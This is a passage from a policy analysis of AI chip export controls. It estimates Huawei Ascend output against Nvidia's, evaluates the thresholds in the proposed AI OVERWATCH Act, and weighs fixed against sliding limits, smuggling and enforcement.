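The 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C but gets about twice as much TPP from each wafer. So McGuire was probably right that domestic manufacturing limited the design, but the lower TPP doesn't mean that Huawei's engineering got worse. The 950's performance density is slightly higher, at about 10 compared with 9.4, and it is 28 per cent faster for developers who use 8-bit floating-point numbers, because the 910C has to do that work at 16 bits.

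### 200,000 chips, 800,000 chips and 1.5 million dies

In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei's "production capacity" for Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. This is the best-known figure for Huawei's 2025 output. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported it as a capacity of just 200,000 chips.

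McGuire cites sources familiar with Huawei's plans who expected 300,000 to 400,000. A Bloomberg story in The Japan Times reported a plan for about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double the 2025 level. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, which fits the lower end of McGuire's range but leaves out the older, single-die 910B.

McGuire attributes the largest figure, 1.5 million, to SemiAnalysis and correctly describes it as a number of dies. That many dies would make 750,000 910Cs or 1.5 million 910Bs, if Huawei had enough memory and lost none in packaging. McGuire adds that SemiAnalysis expected only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025 because of the HBM shortage. But in their September 2025 analysis for the firm, Patel and colleagues forecast 250,000 to 300,000 chips for 2026. For 2025 they expected 805,000, including 653,000 910Cs, and they called the 200,000 figure "significantly off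 the mark". McGuire described the high scenario of 800,000 as double the highest public estimate, but it was close to the 805,000 that SemiAnalysis had forecast three months earlier.

Dies from TSMC explain much of the difference between these figures. Huawei obtained about 2.9 million of them through another company, Sophgo, in breach of US controls. Patel and colleagues calculate that these were enough for 800,000 910Bs, which use one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which use two. Huawei had also helped build a stockpile of 13 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

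Huawei's 805,000 chips from 2025 contain about 1.46 million dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped another 507,000 chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs. Even if a fifth of all packages failed, TSMC's dies alone could have supplied both years' shipments, so the shipments are weak evidence of SMIC's capacity. Lockwood quotes an early press report that SMIC made the 910C's compute dies, but Patel and colleagues say that every 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained contained TSMC dies.

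These figures are all consistent if Kessler meant what China could make without foreign parts, the Bloomberg report covered only 910Cs, and the 1.5 million figure was for dies. But Kessler did not mention foreign parts, and 200,000 was far too low as a forecast of finished chips. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei produced about 800,000 in 2025.

### Output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, which matches a figure the *Wall Street Journal* reported from the company. Huawei sells the 950 in two versions. The 950PR has slower memory and is for reading prompts, while the 950DT has faster memory and is for training and generating text.

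| Chip | Estimated 2026 output | Likely source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese memory slower than HBM | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | about 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | Chinese HBM for 240,000, smuggled HBM for the rest | about 160,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | about 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output of 1.5 million Ascends is therefore about a quarter of Nvidia's by number of chips, but less than 4 per cent by computing power. Huawei is closer to Nvidia in memory bandwidth. According to their specifications, the Ascends have a combined bandwidth of about 3.9 million terabytes per second, which would be 8 per cent of Nvidia's total if every Nvidia chip were a B300. The true figure is lower because Nvidia's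 newest chips, the Rubin generation, have 22 terabytes per second each.

Some forecasts for 2026 are already out of date. Huawei used slower memory for half its chips, though Patel and colleagues had considered it unsuitable for leading models. They had also thought Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's estimate falls halfway between the one million chips in McGuire's median scenario and the two million in the high one.

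Revenue offers a rough check on Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip output. Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Huawei expected AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. Dividing revenue by those estimates gives about $9,400 per chip in 2025 and $8,000 in 2026. A falling average price is surprising in a shortage. The mix of chips may have become cheaper, Huawei may keep many for its own cloud service, or the revenue forecast, based on orders received by April, may be out of date. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of 1.5 million chips may also be too high.

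Evidence of chips in use is less complete. In September 2026, Huawei said it had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", its term for linked systems like the CloudMatrix, to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If each contained 384 chips, that would be about 384,000 910Cs, but Huawei did not give the number of chips per system.

The 950PR entered mass production in March, and the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order it. Systems with 950s were in commercial use by September, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). Huawei planned to offer 950 clusters through its cloud service from 30 September in China and 30 November in other markets, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend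 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). These reports confirm that customers are using the chip, but none gives the number Huawei has delivered out of the planned 750,000.

McGuire considered a scenario in which Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, more than three times Huawei's estimated output for the year. IAPS calculated that the January 2026 rule would cap exports at about 890,000 chips, which roughly equals Huawei's estimated output.

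### Arguments that the gap is closing

Huawei has moved the planned release of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, from the fourth quarter of 2027 to the first. TechNode reports that a system of 4,096 Ascend 960s will reach 8 exaFLOP/s (8 million trillion operations per second) at 8 bits. That works out to just under 2,000 trillion operations per second per chip and a TPP of about 15,600, close to that of the H100 and H200. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) gives the chip's memory bandwidth as 9.6 terabytes per second, which would be higher than the B300's.

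The change also affects forecasts of the gap. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over the 950 in peak 4-bit speed to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027. If the 960DT arrives on time and doubles the 950's speed, as Huawei projects in its roadmap, the lead will be about 9 times instead.

Chinese memory is improving too. CXMT has started limited production of HBM3E, the kind of memory in the H200, according to EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments*. TrendForce cites reports that CXMT plans a large expansion in 2027. Huawei plans to present HBM, still only at the design stage, with twice the data-pin density of the chips Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026).

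The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* presents strong sales as further evidence of progress. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CXMT's third-quarter revenue was about seven times its level a year earlier. But part of the increase came from higher memory prices, and most of CXMT's business is ordinary memory.

Software may matter more than any of these. RTHK's sources said Chinese companies were happier with the 950PR partly because it is more compatible with Nvidia's CUDA programming system. As more Chinese developers use Ascend chips, Huawei will learn from their problems and can improve its software and next designs.

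### Arguments that it is widening

Huawei still cannot get enough memory. According to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E chips work, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, and in testing the performance of CXMT's chips was closer to that of the older HBM3. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that in late November no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, and Huawei had not said who made the memory it was using. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that Huawei admitted supply could not keep up, so an earlier launch date may not mean many more chips.

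The memory shortage has raised prices. Huawei increased the indicated price of a 950DT card by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than $37,000, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000 when it found that the 950DT might match a $40,000 B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar. If the 950DT costs $37,000, the B300 offers almost twice as much bandwidth per dollar and about six times as much 4-bit speed per dollar. But Chinese companies cannot legally import the B300, so many will pay the higher price for the 950DT.

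Nvidia is also improving quickly. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, because Nvidia has access to denser manufacturing processes and is adopting the same techniques as Huawei for joining and stacking dies. As China produces more memory, Huawei's weaker chips become more of a constraint. Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia's advantage over Huawei's Chinese supply of usable HBM will fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will rise from 2.7 to 9 times.

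Multiplying each pair gives Nvidia an overall lead of nearly 200 times in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. The gap is closing by that measure, but these figures count only Ascends with Chinese HBM. Nvidia's 2026 lead over all Ascends is about 26 times. A rise from 26 times in 2026 to 100 times in 2028 would be a fair forecast only if Huawei ran out of foreign HBM and also stopped making chips with slower memory. In 2026 the 950PR alone provides about 380,000 H100-equivalents, well over a third of the roughly one million that Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to support in 2028.

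## How to test a proposed threshold

Forecasts of Chinese and American chip output matter to anyone drafting a threshold, because a line that suits this year's chips may make little sense in three years. An analyst can test a draft rule in six steps:

1. Name the capability that the drafters want to limit, such as training a frontier model or serving one to millions of users.
2. Work out which hardware quantity limits that capability.
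3. List real chips on both sides of the line, including products that nobody wants to control.
4. Ask what a designer would change to get under the line, and what that would cost the user.
5. Check how exporters measure the value, and whether anyone else can verify it.
6. Project the line and the chips forward two or three years.

Asking what a chip designer would change to avoid the threshold would have exposed the main weakness of the 2022 rule. Nvidia escaped that rule by slowing the chip-to-chip links on the A800 and H800.

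### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The most important threshold proposal of late 2026 is the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Senator Jim Banks introduced in April. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a set of chip bills for the annual defence bill on 3 December. Faisal calls the act the centrepiece of the set and says Scott's approval was the last one needed.

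The thresholds below come from the April text. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Brian Mast offered in June, uses the same thresholds. Congress had not released the final text by 4 December, so the numbers could still change. A July article posted by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) says the defence-bill version shortens the ban on top chips from two years to 18 months.

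The bill sorts data-centre chips into two tiers. It applies to buyers in China, Russia and a few other countries, and to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there.

| Tier | Thresholds | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | Any chip in 3A090, or memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s, interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s, or 1,700 GB/s for the two combined | Licence required, with 30 days' notice to Congress |
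| Restricted, whatever the launch date | TPP of 21,000, or TPP of 1,600 with a density of 21 | Officials must refuse |
| Restricted, if first marketed after 1 January 2026 | TPP of 4,800, or 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or 1,600 with a density of 3.2 | Officials must refuse |

### The capability and the quantity behind it

The bill's certifications give a good idea of its aim, though it does not name a single capability. Before approving a licence, officials would have to certify, among other things, that it will not harm the American lead in total installed processing power.

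Total computing power depends on the number of chips as well as their speed, and the bill does not limit the number. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. If 890,000 of Nvidia's chips were H200s sold to China, all of them below the threshold for restricted chips, Nvidia's remaining chips would have only about 12.5 times the computing power of China's combined supply of Huawei chips and H200s.

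Taken literally, the certification would rule out every sale, because any chip sent to China narrows the lead a little. Officials would presumably have to decide how much narrowing counts as harm, and the thresholds don't help them do that.

The bandwidth limits suit the different aim of slowing China's use of finished models. They have the same form as the limits in the April 2025 letters on the H20.

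### Chips on both sides of the line

| Chip | TPP | Density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Position under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 56,000 | over 32 | 8,000 | Restricted |
| H200 | 15,830 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Covered, because of its bandwidth |
| V100 | 2,000 | 2.5 | 900 | Outside |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | 864 | Outside |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | about 1,000 | Outside, as a gaming card |
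| A new chip with the A100's TPP and density | 4,992 | 6.0 | Any | Restricted |

Khawam (2026) wrote in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that the memory limits in the January House version "may" capture the H20. The limits in the April text clearly do, since the H20 has nearly three times the bandwidth threshold. The same limits leave out the old V100, which a control on every chip with HBM would probably have covered.

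The last row shows that officials would have to refuse a new chip with less than a third of the H200's TPP, yet could approve the H200 itself. The drafters evidently accepted this inconsistency because they wanted to stop companies from designing new products for China.

The interconnect limit could also cover products that have little to do with the bill's purpose. A chip can meet the threshold on interconnect bandwidth alone, and DeepSeek's network switches have almost six times the required amount. The bill exempts central processors and products that are not for data centres, but not network equipment, so whether it covers a switch chip depends on whether the chip has a "digital processing unit", which the bill does not define. An explicit exemption for network equipment would remove this ambiguity.

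### What a designer would change

The restricted tier for new chips has no bandwidth test, so Khawam goes too far in writing that chipmakers could not design future chips around the rules. For example, Nvidia could launch a chip in 2027 with the H20's processor and the B300's memory. Its TPP and density would keep it out of the restricted tier, so officials could approve it after notifying Congress.

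Such a chip would still be poor for training, but it would generate text very quickly. With the 30-billion-weight model used earlier, its memory bandwidth would allow one user up to 133 tokens per second, compared with 67 on the H20 and 80 on the H200. With large batches and short conversations, the chip would do no better than the H20 because its processor would be the limit. If Congress wants to stop new inference chips automatically, it needs to add a bandwidth limit to that tier.

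To escape both tiers, the designer would have to keep memory bandwidth below 1,400 GB/s, which would reduce the same user's speed much further, to about 23 tokens per second. At that bandwidth, the links could add no more than about 300 GB/s, a third of the H20's NVLink speed.

A company could also keep selling the H200 without designing a new chip. The phrase "first marketed for sale" would then matter. The H200 is essentially an H100 with newer memory, and the bill does not specify whether a similar upgrade to the H200 would count as a new chip.

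### How exporters would measure it

The bill takes its definitions of TPP and performance density from 3A090 as it stood on 1 January 2026, so exporters have a settled way to calculate both. The bill defines neither kind of bandwidth. BIS defined total DRAM bandwidth later that month for its H200 policy, but the bill does not refer to that definition.

Without a definition of interconnect bandwidth, whether a chip is covered could depend on how its bandwidth is counted. Suppose a chip below the 3A090 thresholds has 1,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth and links that carry 450 GB/s each way. Its combined bandwidth is 1,900 GB/s if both directions count, which makes it a covered chip, but 1,450 GB/s if only one does, which leaves it outside. The A100's processing score was once similarly ambiguous.

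Drafters should also decide whether a software limit counts. Nvidia's drivers prevented RTX 4090 cards from exchanging data directly until 2024, when the start-up Tiny Corp. released modified drivers that removed the block, according to *Whack-a-Chip*. The bill's bandwidth limits have no equivalent of the 2022 wording about chips that a buyer could reprogram.

### The line in 2029

BIS could not change the bill's parameters until 24 months after the Commerce Department sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The April text sets no deadline for the strategy. If the department delivered it in mid-2027, the parameters would stay fixed until mid-2029. Officials would also have to refuse every covered chip until two weeks after delivery, so a delay in the strategy would prolong both the freeze and the temporary ban.

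By then, a TPP of 21,000 would be low by American standards. The B300's TPP is 2.7 times that. Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia's 4-bit speed in 2027 implies a TPP of about 140,000, or 6.7 times the limit.

Huawei's chips could also exceed the threshold. Its Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, should have a TPP of about 15,600. If a successor doubled that before mid-2029, American companies could not legally sell China a chip that matched Huawei's best. This is already true of new American chips, because the TPP of Huawei's 910C is 2.6 times the 4,800 limit.

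### Fixed and sliding thresholds

Drafters disagree about whether Huawei's progress should change the threshold. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, written after the 2025 decision to resume H20 sales, calls the Biden administration's approach "freeze-in-place". That approach holds China's access at a set level, or tightens it, while American chips improve. Under a "sliding scale", Washington would allow better chips as Chinese companies learned to make better ones.

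A fixed line is easy to understand and needs no estimate of what China can make. The American lead grows each time Nvidia releases a faster chip, without any new rule. Beijing also gains nothing by claiming its own chips have caught up.

The case for a sliding scale starts with foreign availability, the traditional argument that an export control achieves little if the buyer can get an equivalent product elsewhere. Once Huawei sells a chip as good as the one Washington forbids, the ban no longer denies China that capability, but it still costs Nvidia revenue and leaves Huawei a large home market where it can improve its software and earn the money for its next design.

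Faster consumer electronics are another reason to raise a fixed threshold over time. At the 36 per cent annual growth that Epoch AI found across many kinds of device, a gaming card with a TPP of 2,560 is succeeded by one above 4,800 in about two years. The government then has to license ordinary gaming cards, add exemptions or raise the limit, as it repeatedly did for computers when limits were set in MTOPS. The AI OVERWATCH Act avoids the problem by exempting gaming cards at any speed, but this makes it easier to pool them as a substitute for data-centre chips.

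Foreign availability is a weak argument against controls on AI chips in 2026 because it depends on quantity as well as quality. A Chinese chip that matches the H200 does not replace it if most buyers cannot get one. Chinese companies have asked to buy 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips, more than twice Huawei's estimated output for the year. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, reports that Lin Junyang, an AI lead at Alibaba, acknowledged that America's advantage in computing power may be "one to two orders of magnitude".

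A sliding scale based on specifications could also loosen quickly. Huawei's 960DT, for example, should have more memory bandwidth than the B300. If a rule let American chips match the best Chinese chip on bandwidth, it would stop limiting the B300's memory bandwidth as soon as Huawei shipped a few 960DTs.

Rhodium Group argues that if Washington relaxes its rules whenever Chinese chips improve, Beijing has an extra reason to fund them, because each advance also brings access to better American products. Chinese companies would buy the American chips but keep investing in Huawei's, because they have seen how suddenly Washington can cut off their supply. Beijing can also steer their purchases through regulation, as with its 2024 energy-efficiency rules, which technically barred new H20 installations.

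A workable sliding scale would have to follow what Chinese companies can buy in volume. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June proposes an official assessment that would help, covering Chinese chips' speed at each precision, memory, links, energy efficiency, manufacturing cost and yield. Without such figures, a fixed threshold with a scheduled review is safer. The bill's two-year lock is harder to defend because it prevents BIS from correcting drafting errors as well as loosening the policy.

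### The argument of *Whack-a-Chip*

Gupta, Walker and Reddie argue in *Whack-a-Chip* that neither kind of threshold will work. They consider hardware-based thresholds futile because Chinese companies adapt to whatever chips they can buy, software keeps making those chips more useful, and chipmakers keep producing new ones just below the limit.

Their main evidence for the first premise is Hunyuan-Large, a model that Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent names the H20 as the training chip in its own notes, and the published code is consistent with that. The code uses a communication library that runs only on Nvidia chips, a 16-bit format that Nvidia introduced with the A100 generation, and a method of direct data exchange that Nvidia reserves for data-centre products. The code alone is not enough to tell whether the chip was an H20 or an H100.

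This is good evidence that Tencent used H20s for the last stage of training, the only stage the published instructions cover. *Whack-a-Chip* also reports that Tencent used A100s for an image model, and links H100s to a project Tencent had worked on. The company may therefore have had better chips for the earlier stages.

The paper makes the adaptation look easier than it was by giving the H20 three-quarters of the H100's performance. Measured by TPP, the H20 has 15 per cent. (The paper's TPP for the RTX 4090 is correct only because two slips cancel out. It labels the datasheet rate as MacTOPS, then leaves out the factor of 2.)

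The premise about software is true. Tencent used 16-bit arithmetic, a mixture-of-experts design and a Microsoft library that splits a model's weights and working data across many chips. But American companies use the same methods on faster chips. If a new technique doubles the speed of both an H20 and an H100, a given model needs half as many H20s, but the H100 is still 6.7 times as fast in training. Better software therefore defeats a control meant to keep China below a fixed capability, but does much less damage to one meant to preserve a lead.

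The prediction about chipmakers has been only partly correct. Nvidia had to cut the RTX 4090's TPP by only about 9 per cent to get the RTX 4090D under the 2023 limit, but it had to cut the H100's by 85 per cent for the H20.

The paper's conclusion also depends on the undefended premise that a control fails if a company below the line can train one strong model. A control can still work by raising the cost of each model and limiting how many a country can train. The 4,500 or so H20s that could have trained Hunyuan-Large in a few months have the same peak speed as about 670 H100s. At $12,000 for an H20 and $30,000 for an H100, the H20s would cost $54 million instead of $20 million, and they would draw almost four times as much power. Tencent could afford that for one model, but the extra cost and power become a serious constraint across dozens of experiments and a service with millions of users.

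That reply doesn't help a government that fears a single dangerous model. In that case *Whack-a-Chip* is largely right, since a rich company will pay two or three times as much to get what it wants. *Whack-a-Chip* proposes defining harmful uses, building benchmarks for them, and training models on limited hardware to see how well they do. Officials could use the same experiments to test a draft threshold, because the results would directly measure the cost to the user.

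### End use, diversion and enforcement

An H200 has the same TPP whether it recommends products for a shop or analyses satellite images for an army. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require officials to certify that a buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support military or surveillance work, which they cannot determine from a chip's datasheet. Khawam cites researchers at the Center for a New American Security who found similar promises in the January 2026 rule hard to verify, because buyers can redirect chips once the chips are inside China. The Defense Department already lists Tencent, one of the likely buyers, as a Chinese military company.

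Stricter thresholds do not stop smuggling, and they may make it more profitable. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive told senators on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with the company's chips into China. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad, according to Faisal. Tracking built into the chip works between inspections, but it has to withstand tampering. Physical audits avoid that problem if inspectors are available and can get access to the site.

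Enforcement also depends on political will. The House version of the bill would let Congress block a licence by joint resolution, a procedure borrowed from the law on arms sales. Khawam counts about 300 such resolutions against arms sales since the 1970s, none of which stopped a sale, because Congress would normally have to override a presidential veto. An administration that wanted to sell covered chips could probably do so, wherever Congress set the threshold.
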